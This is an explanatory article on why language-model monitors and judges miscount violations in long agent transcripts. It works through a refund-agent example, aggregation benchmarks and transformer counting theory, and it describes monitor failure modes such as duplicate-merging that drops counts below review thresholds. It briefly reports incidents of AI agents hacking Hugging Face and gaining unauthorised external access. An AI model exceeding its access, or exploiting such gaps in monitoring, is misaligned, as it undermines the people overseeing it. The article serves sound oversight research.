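# Counting and aggregation errors in language models used as monitors and judges

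## What monitors and judges are asked to add up

A monitor is a language model that reads what an AI agent did and reports rule-breaking or harmful actions. The agent is usually a language model too, and it acts by calling tools to do things like send emails, edit files or issue refunds, sometimes over hundreds of steps. A transcript is the full record of such a session, including messages, tool calls and their results. A judge is a language model that scores an output, usually against written criteria. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, sketches a judge for a customer-support agent. The judge checks whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and based its answers on the company's policy, and these three verdicts then have to be combined into one grade.

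People hand this reading to models because there is too much of it to do themselves. In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a swarm of agents that had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left behind about 1,300 transcripts, and the news site Semafor put their total length at roughly 10,000 novels. METR's small team used AI analysts to go through them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as now the main oversight of the agents that AI companies run internally.

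Monitors and judges often report a number. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of transcripts in five months, and the trade publication SecurityBrief reported about 1,000 conversations with moderate-severity alerts and no real ones at the highest severity. Aggregation means combining judgments on many items into one answer, such as a count, a sum or the most common label. An item is one unit to judge and count, such as an action, a message or a criterion. Models that judge single items well often get the total wrong when there are many, especially in a one-pass count, where the model reads every item in a single prompt and gives the total without using tools.

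### Finding one thing

Some oversight questions need no total. The answer to "Did the agent ever do X?" is yes once one clear instance is found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind through about 481 million transcripts, for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan, about 2% of the total. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity.

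Answering "no" takes more work than answering "yes", because a "no" is only as reliable as the search's coverage. Anthropic's earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of sessions with internet access, which included one of the four incidents. Still, in a search for one thing, nearly all of the text is irrelevant to the answer.

In aggregation, most of the text bears on the answer. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its test of long inputs with most earlier ones, which hid a fact or two in a long text, so a model could treat the rest as noise. Its questions require the model to classify many short entries and pool the results: how many entries carry a given label, which label is most frequent, which labels go with which users, and how the mix changed after a certain date. A company overseeing an agent has similar questions. It may want to know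 how many violations there were, how much money they involved, which kind was most common and whether things got worse after an update. A violation is an item, or a set of items taken together, that breaks a stated rule. No single entry is enough to answer such a question, and a mistake on any one of them can change the answer.

### A refund agent

As a running example, suppose a customer-service agent handles 400 refund actions in one session. Each action takes up about 300 tokens (the word pieces that language models read) and contains the customer's request, the refund call with its amount, the result, and any approval, which a supervisor gives in ordinary prose. The transcript is therefore about 120,000 tokens long. If a monitor reads it all at once, that is also the context length, the amount of text in the prompt.

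That is long for a research benchmark, though real investigations usually involve more text. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on two sets of transcripts. The median length was 27,800 tokens in the set from a sabotage benchmark and 3,600 in the set from simulated airline and shop service. The agents in the Hugging Face case often left transcripts of millions of tokens.

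The company has three rules. Any refund above $200 needs approval. No customer may receive more than $500 in total. If a session contains more than 10 approval violations, a person must review it. This transcript contains 12, so a person must review it, but a count that is too low by two would prevent the review.

Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a monitor judges single items. Recall is the share of violations it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of compliant items it flags. Suppose the monitor flags 9 of the 12 unapproved refunds and 4 of the 388 compliant ones. Its recall is 75%, its false positive rate is about 1%, and its count is 13. The count is off by only one and triggers the review, although the monitor missed three violations and flagged four compliant refunds. A monitor with the same recall and no false positives would report 9, which would not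 trigger the review. A total can be more or less accurate than the individual judgments, depending on whether their errors cancel.

### What counts as one

Before counting anything, someone has to decide what one item is. The OpenAI figures are counts of conversations, so the refund transcript adds one to the total whether it contains one violation or twelve. For their simplest rules, Nagarajan and colleagues counted completed actions, using a script that read the tool log and recorded a violation only when a forbidden call had succeeded. That suits a company that cares about money leaving its account, but one concerned with what the agent was trying to do might also count failed attempts, and would get a higher number from the same transcript. The same choice arises for judges, since "polite and accurate" can be one criterion or two.

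Repeats also make counting harder. Suppose the payment system times out on an unapproved refund of $260 and the agent sends the call again. If only the second call went through, the log has two entries for one refund. If both did, there were two unapproved refunds, and the customer has received $520, which also breaks the $500 limit. The agent may also mention the refund again an hour later, in a summary for its supervisor. Repeats are common in ordinary conversation too. Bertsch and colleagues based half of their test on transcripts of a *Dungeons & Dragons* show, in which the players may discuss one spell for many turns, come back to it after a long gap or later revise what happened. The number of times spells are mentioned can therefore differ from the number of spells cast. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from insurance, where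 a system can count the same loss twice because it appears under two claim numbers.

Merging duplicates can also wrongly bring a count below the threshold for review. In another of their insurance examples, company policy sends any application with three or more material exceptions to a senior person. The system starts with four. One step finds that two addresses are the same property, another removes a past loss as a duplicate, and a third classifies a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. The final count is one, so nobody senior sees the application. Kurady and colleagues distinguish correcting an error, such as deleting a database row that a retry had copied, from choosing among several reasonable readings in a way that makes an exception disappear. Two such choices would change the result for the refund transcript, because a monitor that treated two of the 12 violations as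 repeats of others would report 10, and the threshold is more than 10.

So the rule for duplicates should be written down before anyone sees a total. Nagarajan and colleagues took similar precautions with their test policies, freezing the wording before the evaluation and leaving out two policies whose wording was ambiguous.

A rule can also apply to either single actions or a running total, and the two kinds can be worded almost identically. Anthropic's sketch of a support agent includes a check that a refund call is for at most $100. A policy in *Write Once, Check Many* forbids totals charged or refunded above $100. An agent that issues three $40 refunds passes the check but violates the policy.

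Kurady and colleagues base their argument on cases like that of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90, each within the per-purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. They distinguish step-level monitors, which see one action at a time, from trace-level monitors, which see the history. They argue that making a step-level monitor more accurate does not help here because no single step contains the evidence. This seems logically right, but their examples are constructed, so they don't show how often real agents break rules in this way.

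One customer in the refund transcript shows the same pattern, with three refunds of $180 that total $540. None of them needs approval on its own. One could defend counting the set as one violation, counting each refund as a violation, or counting only the last refund, which took the total over the limit. Here the set counts as one violation because the rule applies per customer.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts policies more finely, by what a check has to look at. Some policies depend on the current call alone, some on data from earlier in the session, some on how recently an earlier event happened, and some on the meaning of free text. Whether a refund exceeds $200 depends on the call alone. The $500 limit depends on earlier refunds, and a limit of $500 a month would also depend on when they were made. Whether a supervisor's "fine, but only this once"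 covers a given refund depends on meaning, which a fixed rule over the tool log cannot settle. If no policy depended on meaning, the company could use a short script instead of a language model.

### How the work grows

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposes having a model handle a long prompt through code. The paper argues that the length of text a model can manage depends on the task, and it sorts tasks by how much of the input the answer draws on as the input grows.

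In a constant task the relevant part stays the same size. Their example is a phrase hidden in unrelated text. In the refund transcript it would be the question of whether the agent ever paid a particular bank account: one record answers it, whether the session has 400 refunds or 4,000. (The monitor still has to get through the rest to find it.)

Counting approval violations is a linear task. The monitor has to judge each of the 400 refunds, so twice as many refunds would require twice as many judgments. Zhang and colleagues use questions from OOLONG for linear tasks.

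A quadratic task requires comparing items with each other. Suppose the company suspects that some people are collecting refunds under several names, and the only clue is that their requests are written similarly. Any refund might match any other, so 400 refunds give 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 pairs to consider. With 800 refunds there are 319,600 pairs, about four times as many. Zhang and colleagues tested this class by modifying OOLONG so that the answer is a list of matching pairs.

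A task's class can depend on the quality of the records. Adding up refunds per customer is linear if each refund carries a reliable customer number, because the monitor can go through the transcript once and keep a running sum for each number. Without those numbers, the monitor has to compare pairs of refunds. Kurady and colleagues list this problem among the ways their proposed detector can fail. If one person appears under several aliases or accounts, the sums are for the wrong groups, and keeping a more complete record does not correct them.

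### Which totals survive splitting

Linear work is easy to split, so a monitor can read a 120,000-token transcript in chunks, each sent to the model in a separate call, instead of all at once. Whether the answers from the chunks are enough to compute the total depends on the kind of total. *Data Cube*, a 1990s paper by Gray and colleagues on computing subtotals in databases, divides totals into three classes. Distributive totals, such as counts, sums, minimums and maximums, can be computed from the same totals for the parts. Algebraic totals, such as the average, can be computed from a fixed-size summary of each part. For holistic totals, such as the median, no summary of fixed size is always enough.

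The refund transcript, split after the first hundred refunds, might give these figures:

| Total | Refunds 1–100 | Refunds 101–400 | Combining only the two answers | True answer for all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval violations | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Money refunded | $6,000 | $30,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Largest refund | $450 | $380 | $450 | $450 |
| Average refund | $60 | $100 | $80 | $90 |
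| Different customers | 80 | 190 | 270 | 230 |
| Median refund | $45 | $85 | $65 | $78 |
| Most common reason | late delivery | wrong item | no answer | damaged goods |
| Customers above $500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The violation count, the refund total and the largest refund can be merged across chunks if each chunk returns the number itself. If each chunk instead returns a verdict on whether it contains more than 10 violations, both verdicts are no although the total is higher, and the review never happens. The chunks also must not overlap. *A Cube Algebra with Comparative Operations* (2022) illustrates distributive totals with a year's sum built from monthly sums, and its definition requires the parts to be disjoint. A refund that falls into two chunks inflates the count and the sum but doesn't change the maximum.

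The average is wrong because the second chunk has three times as many refunds. An easy fix is to return the sum and number of refunds for each chunk, which gives an average of $36,000 / 400 = $90.

The median has no such simple fix. Chunks with medians of $45 and $85 can have different overall medians depending on the refunds in them, so each chunk must return the amounts themselves. The most common reason for a refund is easier to combine. "Damaged goods" came second in both chunks, with 35 and 110 refunds, but first overall, with 145. Gray and colleagues put the most frequent value in the same class as the median, but that assumes an open-ended range of values. If a company has a fixed list of six reasons, each chunk can return six counts, which can then be added together.

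The counts of different customers in the two chunks can't simply be added, because 40 people appear in both. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) discuss the general problem in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, using the example of users who report errors. The same user can appear in several parts of a record, so the computation has to retain who the users were as well as how many each part contained. With 230 customers, a list of customer numbers does this exactly. For very long records, Song and colleagues use a two-kilobyte summary that estimates the number of different identities. On a million records its average error was 1.6%, and merging the summaries of as many as 256 segments gave exactly the same estimate as a single pass.

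The last row of the table is the customer with three refunds of $180. Two fall in the first chunk and one in the second, so the customer's totals are $360 and $180, and the model correctly reports for each chunk that nobody has gone over $500. To catch the $540 total, the model has to return a table of customers and amounts for each chunk, including every customer who is under $500 so far.

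## How accurate a count is when the model reads everything at once

The company could also put the whole transcript, with all 400 refunds, into one prompt and ask how many lacked approval. This one-pass count takes a single call and no programming. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) measured how often such totals are right when every item is easy on its own.

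### From 2 items to 2,000

Chen and colleagues gave 16 models eight tasks. Seven involved counting, such as how many film reviews are positive, how many numbers are odd, or how many times a set of sentences names a person. The eighth was to add up the answers to a list of short arithmetic questions. The lists had between 2 and 2,000 items, or up to 200 for news articles, which are longer. For each task and list size, they drew five random lists.

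Chen and colleagues first gave the items one at a time to nine of the models and kept only those that all nine answered correctly, so that no single item was hard. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't take part in this filter, but the researchers expect that these models would have done about as well. So when a model miscounts the odd numbers in a list, the reason isn't that it can't tell odd from even.

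Only exact answers counted as correct. With fewer than 50 items, the average success rate was above 60% on every task except the arithmetic sum. Success rates for all 16 models dropped noticeably above 200 items. At 1,000 items or more, no model succeeded more than 40% of the time, and at 2,000 items the success rates were below 20%. Shuffling the items made little difference. The refund transcript has 400 items, so it is past the point where the drop begins.

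Across all list sizes, GPT-5 succeeded in an average of 81.8% of tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80.3%, Grok 4 in 70.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 60.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average, 37.7%. These averages overstate the models' accuracy on long lists, because seven of the ten list sizes were 200 or smaller.

### Wrong labels and wrong totals

A total can be wrong because the model misjudged an item or because it added up correct judgments badly. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues ran a second version of the test on 12 of the cheaper models, which had to write a label for every item before giving the total. In some failures, all the labels were right and the total was still wrong. A monitor might, for example, correctly mark 12 refunds as unapproved and then report 14. Above 100 items, failures with both kinds of error became much more common and made up roughly 25% to 45% of all failures.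 Better judgment of single items would therefore not be enough to fix the count.

In 171 of the 4,620 tests in this version, the model labelled only some of the items, almost always on lists of 500 or more. Only 27 of those 171 answers warned the user, for example by suggesting smaller batches, and 19 of those 27 came from one model, GPT-5 Nano.

These omissions were visible because the model had to print its labels. A monitor that outputs only a number could stop judging refunds after the first 250 and still return a count that looks normal.

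### More items or more text

A longer list also makes a longer prompt, so the drop might come from the amount of text. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a block of filler sentences about green grass and blue sky to each item, which raised the average length from about 136 tokens to 326. Success rates at each list size stayed about the same, and the filler's position within the item made little difference.

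Chen and colleagues also calculated Spearman correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity falls as another rises (−1 means it always does, and 0 means no relationship). The correlation with success was −0.61 for the number of items and −0.37 for the length of the prompt. Part of the effect of length comes from the number of items, because more items make a longer prompt. To separate the two, they built extra lists from the longest and shortest items in each dataset and compared lists with the same number of items. Among these, the correlation between length and success was always between −0.15 and 0.15, which is weak enough to be chance.

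The padding test is probably the less convincing of the two. Markers labelled the filler as irrelevant, and each block repeated the same few sentences seven times, so a model could easily ignore it. The extra text in the lists of long items was real content. *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs*, an earlier benchmark of database-style questions about large collections of text, similarly found that the amount of information in the prompt affected accuracy more than the prompt's length did.

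Length matters more when the model has to find the items first. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered between 1 and 20 short records through unrelated text and asked models how many there were. They ran each test with and without reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In reasoning mode, the small open model Gemma-4-E4B counted five records correctly every time in a 1,000-token text, but 43% of the time in a 20,000-token text. A larger model from the same family was correct 93% of the time at the longer length.

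I think the two results are compatible, because Chen and colleagues numbered every item in their lists, so the models didn't have to search for anything. An agent's transcript falls in between, since refund calls have a fixed format and are easy to spot, but a supervisor's approval may be half a sentence in a message about something else.

Reasoning mode greatly improved accuracy in the scattered-record test. Without it, median accuracy in 1,000-token texts was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. With it, the models' average accuracy rose by 28 to 63 percentage points, although they still made errors on large counts in long texts. Counting the entries of a short, plain list is much easier. In *The Position Curse* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model correctly gave the length of lists of up to 20 items 96% of the time, and the 9-billion-parameter model did so every time.

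### OOLONG

The best-known test of one-pass aggregation is OOLONG, whose questions about labels, users and dates came up earlier. Its synthetic half uses ten existing datasets of short texts, such as spam messages, film reviews and news headlines. Bertsch and colleagues attached a random date and user number to each text and joined the texts into documents of between 1,000 and 4 million tokens. They chose the mix of labels at random, so a model can't do well by assuming that half of all film reviews are positive. They also removed the very small share of texts that two weaker models both misjudged.

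The other half uses transcripts of the *Dungeons & Dragons* show *Critical Role*, with questions such as how many times the players rolled dice in an episode or how many spells of some type they cast. Bertsch and colleagues took the correct answers from statistics that fans had already recorded by hand. The inputs range from a single episode of about 55,000 tokens to 24 episodes totaling 1.3 million tokens. This half is closer to an agent's transcript because the events are part of one continuous conversation rather than separate entries.

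A numerical answer gets partial credit. If the correct number is y and the model answers ŷ, the score is

0.75^|y − ŷ|

so each additional unit of error reduces the score by a quarter. Take the 12 approval violations in the refund transcript. An answer of 12 scores 1, an answer of 11 or 13 scores 0.75, and an answer of 10 or 14 scores 0.75² ≈ 0.56. The rule doesn't distinguish between 10 and 14, although only the answer of 10 would prevent the company's review. It also depends on the absolute error. Being off by 5 scores about 0.24 whether the true number is 10 or 1,000. Answers that are labels, dates or users must match exactly in the synthetic half. An OOLONG score of 46 therefore doesn't mean that 46% of the answers were right.

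These are the scores of four leading models of 2025 on the synthetic half:

| Model | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| o3 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 63.2 | 44.9 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 |

GPT-5's score fell only slightly as the input grew from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, but it had dropped by almost half at 128,000. On the real transcripts, its score fell from 58.7 with one episode to 36.5 with three episodes (about 175,000 tokens).

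OOLONG cannot separate the effect of document length from that of the number of items, because both grow together. A spam message takes about 57 tokens with its date and user number, so an 8K-token document holds roughly 140 messages and a 128K-token document holds roughly 2,200. Film reviews average 376 tokens, so a 128K-token document holds only about 330. The refund transcript, with 400 records of 300 tokens, is most like the film reviews.

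Bertsch and colleagues also gave GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano the correct label next to each text, so for most questions the models only had to find the relevant entries and add them up. The labels raised scores by 0.79 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer documents. If the errors had come mainly from misjudged texts and accumulated with length, the labels should have helped most in the longest documents. The result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models can label every text correctly and still report the wrong total.

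Questions about change over time, such as whether a label became more common after a certain date, were consistently the hardest. Whether violations increased after an update is a question of this kind, so I would trust a one-pass answer to it less than a plain count.

### Several totals at once

A company rarely wants only one number. It may ask for the violations of each of its three rules, or for the refunds by each of six reasons. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, asked models to count one, three or six different words in the same paragraph. Each model had five attempts at each problem, and the score is the share of problems for which at least one attempt was right. On the longer paragraphs, these were the results for some models that are now old:

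| Model | One word | Three words | Six words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 50% | 30% |

Even o1 fell below 40% with three or more words once the paragraphs were much longer.

More counts mean more chances for a mistake, so lower accuracy on several counts at once doesn't necessarily mean that models lose track. A model that counted any given word correctly half the time, independently of the others, would have a 97% chance of getting a single word right at least once in five attempts. Its chance of getting three words right in the same attempt would be only 49%, which is very close to GPT-4o's result. For six words, though, the same calculation gives 8%, and GPT-4o scored 30%. So each count may be no harder in a list than alone. Either way, the company's full breakdown is less likely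 to be right than any one of its numbers.

Some totals, such as the number of different customers, are harder than a simple count because repeats must be counted only once. Song and colleagues compared direct reading of the whole text with their compact summary of identities on 174 questions that depend on such totals. Direct reading scored 63.2 points lower with a Qwen model and 56.3 points lower with a Gemma model. *Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs* found that questions about the largest or smallest value were easier than other aggregation questions and suffered less from longer prompts. A monitor that reliably finds the largest refund may therefore still miscount the refunds that broke a rule.

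### Counting compared with other reading tasks

A longer text makes most reading tasks harder, so the fall in counting accuracy could be part of a general decline. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested this on 35 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters). Roig generated documents from a database, so every question had a known answer. Some questions needed a fact from a single document, while others asked the model to count, add, compare or list facts from several.

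Accuracy on the aggregation questions fell the fastest. With 32,000 tokens of documents, Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93.1% of them correctly, about the same as its 92.9% on single-document questions. With 200,000 tokens, it still answered 81.7% of the single-document questions correctly, but only 60.7% of the aggregation questions. Smaller models often had a large gap even at 32,000 tokens, where Qwen3 14B scored 82.8% on single-document questions and 43.7% on aggregation questions. Roig's aggregation category covers more than counting, and his longer prompts also contain more documents, so these results don't isolate the effect of length on counting. They do suggest that a monitor's accuracy at finding single facts in a long transcript is a poor guide to the accuracy of its totals.

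A newer model shows a similar gap on real discussions. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions about complete online threads with a median length of about 73,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered 74.5% of the questions about the meaning of a single comment, but only 49.1% of those about how positions or roles are distributed across part of a thread. Guessing would give 25%. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised the scores to 79.4% and 53.1%, so the gap remained. These questions require more social judgment than a refund count does, which may account for some of the errors.

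In the test most similar to a monitor's work, *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) asks models to count events in the records of AI agents. On 20 records from agents acting in simulated environments, one-pass accuracy fell from 100% to 80% as the average number of events to count rose from 14 to 53. The sample is small, but the decline begins with far fewer items than the refund transcript has. The correct answers also come directly from the logged actions and observations, which leaves little room for dispute about what counts. A later section covers the separate question of whether a monitor notices a violation at all in a long transcript.

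### Are the tests unfair?

Some of the low scores have causes other than bad counting. The most obvious is the output limit. Chen and colleagues allowed at most 20,000 tokens per answer, or 10 tokens per item for a list of 2,000. A model that works through such a list in writing may run out of room. When the models had to print all their labels, the share of answers that the scoring program couldn't read rose to nearly 30% at 2,000 items. The longest lists also exceeded some models' input limits.

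Chen and colleagues may have made this worse by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. Roig found that at 128,000 tokens and above, a temperature of zero made models much more likely to repeat themselves until they hit the output limit.

OOLONG has the same problem in places. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interface returned no text if the model used up its token allowance while reasoning, and Bertsch and colleagues scored these cases as zero. Gemini's fall to 25.1 therefore partly reflects how often it ran out of tokens. On the real transcripts, where this didn't happen, it still scored 47.9 with three episodes and beat GPT-5. DeepSeek R1 is a more extreme case. It scored below random guessing on the synthetic half, and 60% of its responses contained no answer. It apparently tried to label every entry before deciding which ones mattered, and it often ran out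 of space before finishing.

I don't think output limits explain the whole decline, though. In the main version of the test by Chen and colleagues, where the model only had to give the total, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a valid answer 99.7% of the time but a correct one only 60.3% of the time. Accuracy was already falling at 200 items, when the limit still allowed 100 tokens of output per item. A fairer criticism of the test is that the prompt asked for only a brief explanation before the total, which left a model without reasoning mode little opportunity to work through the list.

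Cut-off inputs can also look like counting errors. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, one-pass reading answered only 49.3% of all the questions correctly, but the prompt included only part of each record from the software tasks. The fall from 100% to 80% is more informative because the model could see those 20 records in full.

When only exact totals count as correct, even a low error rate per item can produce low scores on long lists. A model that misjudges one item in 1,000 gets every label right in about 82% of lists with 200 items, but in only 14% of lists with 2,000. Some of its other totals will still be right because errors cancel out, but a model whose accuracy nearly collapses at 2,000 items may still be very good at judging single items.

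How much this matters depends on the size of the errors, which varied a lot between models. On lists where they got labels wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 5.5 wrong labels and Grok 4 Fast averaged 117. Errors as small as Gemini's would hardly affect a chart of monthly violations, but they could easily change the outcome of a rule with a threshold of 10. The decline also appears under OOLONG's partial-credit scoring, although that scoring is strict with large totals too.

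Finally, the models had no tools. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the synthetic half by having a model label each entry separately and then adding up the labels itself. They defend the test partly by pointing out that real users upload whole files and rarely split up the work. That is reasonable for someone with a spreadsheet of reviews, but a company building a monitor can choose a better method, and letting the model use code raises OOLONG scores. The results in this section apply to monitors and judges that read everything in one call and answer directly.

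Giving a model more time to think doesn't reliably make its counts more accurate. Bertsch and colleagues compared high and low reasoning effort in GPT-5-nano and found that high effort helped with short documents but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. They suspect that the model writes out a label for every entry when it has enough room and stops doing so when it doesn't.

### Results for newer models

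The OOLONG scores in the table are out of date, since all four models are from 2025. Fewer results have been published for models released in 2026, and most come from other tests. Chen and colleagues tested two models from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither beat GPT-5, although Gemini came within two points.

As far as I can tell, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is the newest leading model with published results on OOLONG. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) tested it on documents of 10,000 to 320,000 tokens and describes the benchmark as not yet saturated by frontier models. The paper's fine-tuned model scored below GPT-5.4 on the shortest documents and matched it above 40,000 tokens. The sample was small, with ten questions of each of three types.

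*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on several kinds of long-context task, most of them at 128,000 tokens. The models did quite well on some of the easier versions, but their performance fell sharply as the tasks became harder. Most answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, so the objection about output also applies here.

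*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) tests an older model, GPT-5, which scores 59.2 on OOLONG when it reads the full text in one pass. This score isn't comparable with GPT-5's 46.4, because the 199 questions in this test come from a different part of the benchmark, with documents of 1,000 to 4 million tokens.

Nobody seems to have published OOLONG scores, or counting accuracy on a 400-item list, for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the leading models as of December 2026. They may well count much better than GPT-5 did.

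## Why transformers lose count

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and every layer then changes these vectors in two steps. In the attention step, each token's vector takes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to choose the next token of its answer. So when the model counts in one pass without reasoning, all the information about the total has to reach that one vector before the model writes its first digit.

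### Attention takes an average

Attention computes a weighted average of what earlier tokens contribute, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose an earlier layer has marked every violation with a 1 and every compliant item with a 0, and attention weights all items equally. The average is then 0.3 whether there are 3 violations in 10 items or 30 in 100. Because the average gives only the proportion of violations, the model also needs the number of items to recover the count.

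*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point by repeating an entire input, which doubles the correct count but leaves the average unchanged. Real transformers can tell the two inputs apart because they add information about each token's position, though a marker on the last position alone would be enough.

Even when the model has the list's length, it can recover the count only if the average is precise enough. In a list of 10 items, one more violation raises the average by 0.1. Among the 400 refunds in the running example, 12 violations give an average of 0.03 and 11 give 0.0275, so an error of little more than 0.001 in the average is enough to change the count.

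Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, calculated what this costs in a single attention layer. Their task is to count the spaces in a text that ends with a special marker. If the layer ignores the letters and gives the end marker γ times the weight of one space, then n spaces together receive this share of the attention:

n / (n + γ)

With γ = 10, the first space raises the share from 0 to 0.091, the twelfth raises it from 0.524 to 0.545, and the hundredth adds less than 0.001. A larger γ makes the steps more even but also smaller, so the rest of the model has to magnify them more. They prove that if a model reads the count off as a single number and rounds it, γ must grow with the square of the maximum length and the model's weights must grow in proportion to that length.

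If the layer adds up the contributions without dividing by the total weight, it counts exactly at any length with fixed weights, so the averaging is the obstacle in this setting. But a language model chooses among output tokens, so it is closer to another design in the same paper, which stores a vector for each possible count. That design avoids the growing weights, but it needs more vectors as the length increases, and the margin between neighbouring counts shrinks in the paper's constructions.

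### Two ways to count, and their limits

Yehudai and colleagues study whether a transformer can count how often the last token of a sequence occurs in it. This depends on the sequence length n, the vocabulary size m (the number of different tokens) and the embedding dimension d (the number of entries in each vector).

If d is at least m, each distinct token can have its own coordinate, and one layer is enough to count. In the paper's example sequence, a a b b a c c d a, the token a becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), b becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The nine vectors add up to (4, 2, 2, 1), a histogram of the sequence. Attention with equal weights produces this histogram divided by nine, so the model again needs the length to recover the counts. The last token is a, so the MLP picks out the first coordinate and the answer is 4.

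Real vocabularies are much larger than the embedding dimension, so some token vectors must overlap, and copies of one token then affect the count of another. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model examined in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026), has a vocabulary of m = 151,936 tokens and vectors of d = 4,096 numbers. When m is at least 2d, the largest overlap between two vectors of length 1 is at least 1/√(2d − 1), or about 0.011 for this model. If a sequence contained 12 copies of one token in the worst pair and 388 of the other, the histogram would give about 16 instead of 12. More generally, Yehudai and colleagues prove that some sequences of n tokens always produce an error of at least the order of √n.

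The alternative, CountAttend, works with far smaller vectors. The last token gives a high attention weight to copies of itself and almost none to anything else, so each of k copies receives a weight of about 1/k. A position marker lets the layer extract the weight on the last token, and the MLP converts 1/k back into k.

That conversion is the hard part because the values get closer together as the count grows. The values 1/11 and 1/12 differ by 0.0076, but 1/199 and 1/200 differ by only 0.000025. An MLP of the type the paper studies computes a function made of straight segments, and it needs a number of segments proportional to n to follow the curve closely enough to separate all counts up to n. The network's width must therefore grow with the context length, so a model of fixed width that counts this way will fail beyond some length.

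Yehudai and colleagues also prove a limit on counting the most frequent token in a one-layer transformer. The product of the embedding dimension, the number of attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel) and the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of m, the number of distinct possible tokens, and n, the sequence length. The proof uses a sequence whose first half lists one set of items and whose second half lists another. An item appears twice only if the sets overlap, and deciding whether they do requires about n bits of communication between the halves, all of which must pass through the attention layer. This limit hardly matters for counting the most common of six refund reasons, provided that the model has already reduced each refund to its reason.

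### Why a deployed model need not fail

These results don't prove that a particular model will miscount a particular transcript. The √n error applies only to the histogram method, and the growing width applies only to CountAttend. The communication argument covers only one-layer models, and Yehudai and colleagues point out that deeper models can spread information across all the tokens' vectors.

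They do have a bound for any number of layers. It concerns sequences of N copies of one token followed by a query token, and for some such sequence it gives

error ≥ N/2 − K·R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

where R is the maximum length of a token's vector and K limits how strongly the network's output can respond to a change in its input. With the vocabulary and dimension of Qwen3-8B, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.0029. For N = 400 the bound is then 200 − 343·K·R, which is negative as soon as K·R exceeds about 0.6. K is almost certainly far larger than that in a network with 36 layers, so the theorem rules out nothing at this size.

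A monitor's task also differs from counting exact copies of a token. If earlier layers have labelled each refund as a violation or not, the model has to distinguish only two symbols, and vocabulary size matters much less. The averaging problem that Shaffy and colleagues describe would remain, but for any fixed maximum length, such as 400 refunds, some set of weights solves it. Their results don't show whether training finds those weights.

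The experiments by Yehudai and colleagues only partly support the theory. In small transformers that they trained, errors rose as the vocabulary outgrew the embedding dimension, and extra layers delayed the rise without preventing it. They also asked four existing models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to count in lists of up to 30 numbers and answer immediately. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the lists grew, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 did far better. But these lists contained at most eight different numbers, and models of this size could easily give each of eight vectors its own coordinate, so overcrowded vectors don't obviously explain these failures.

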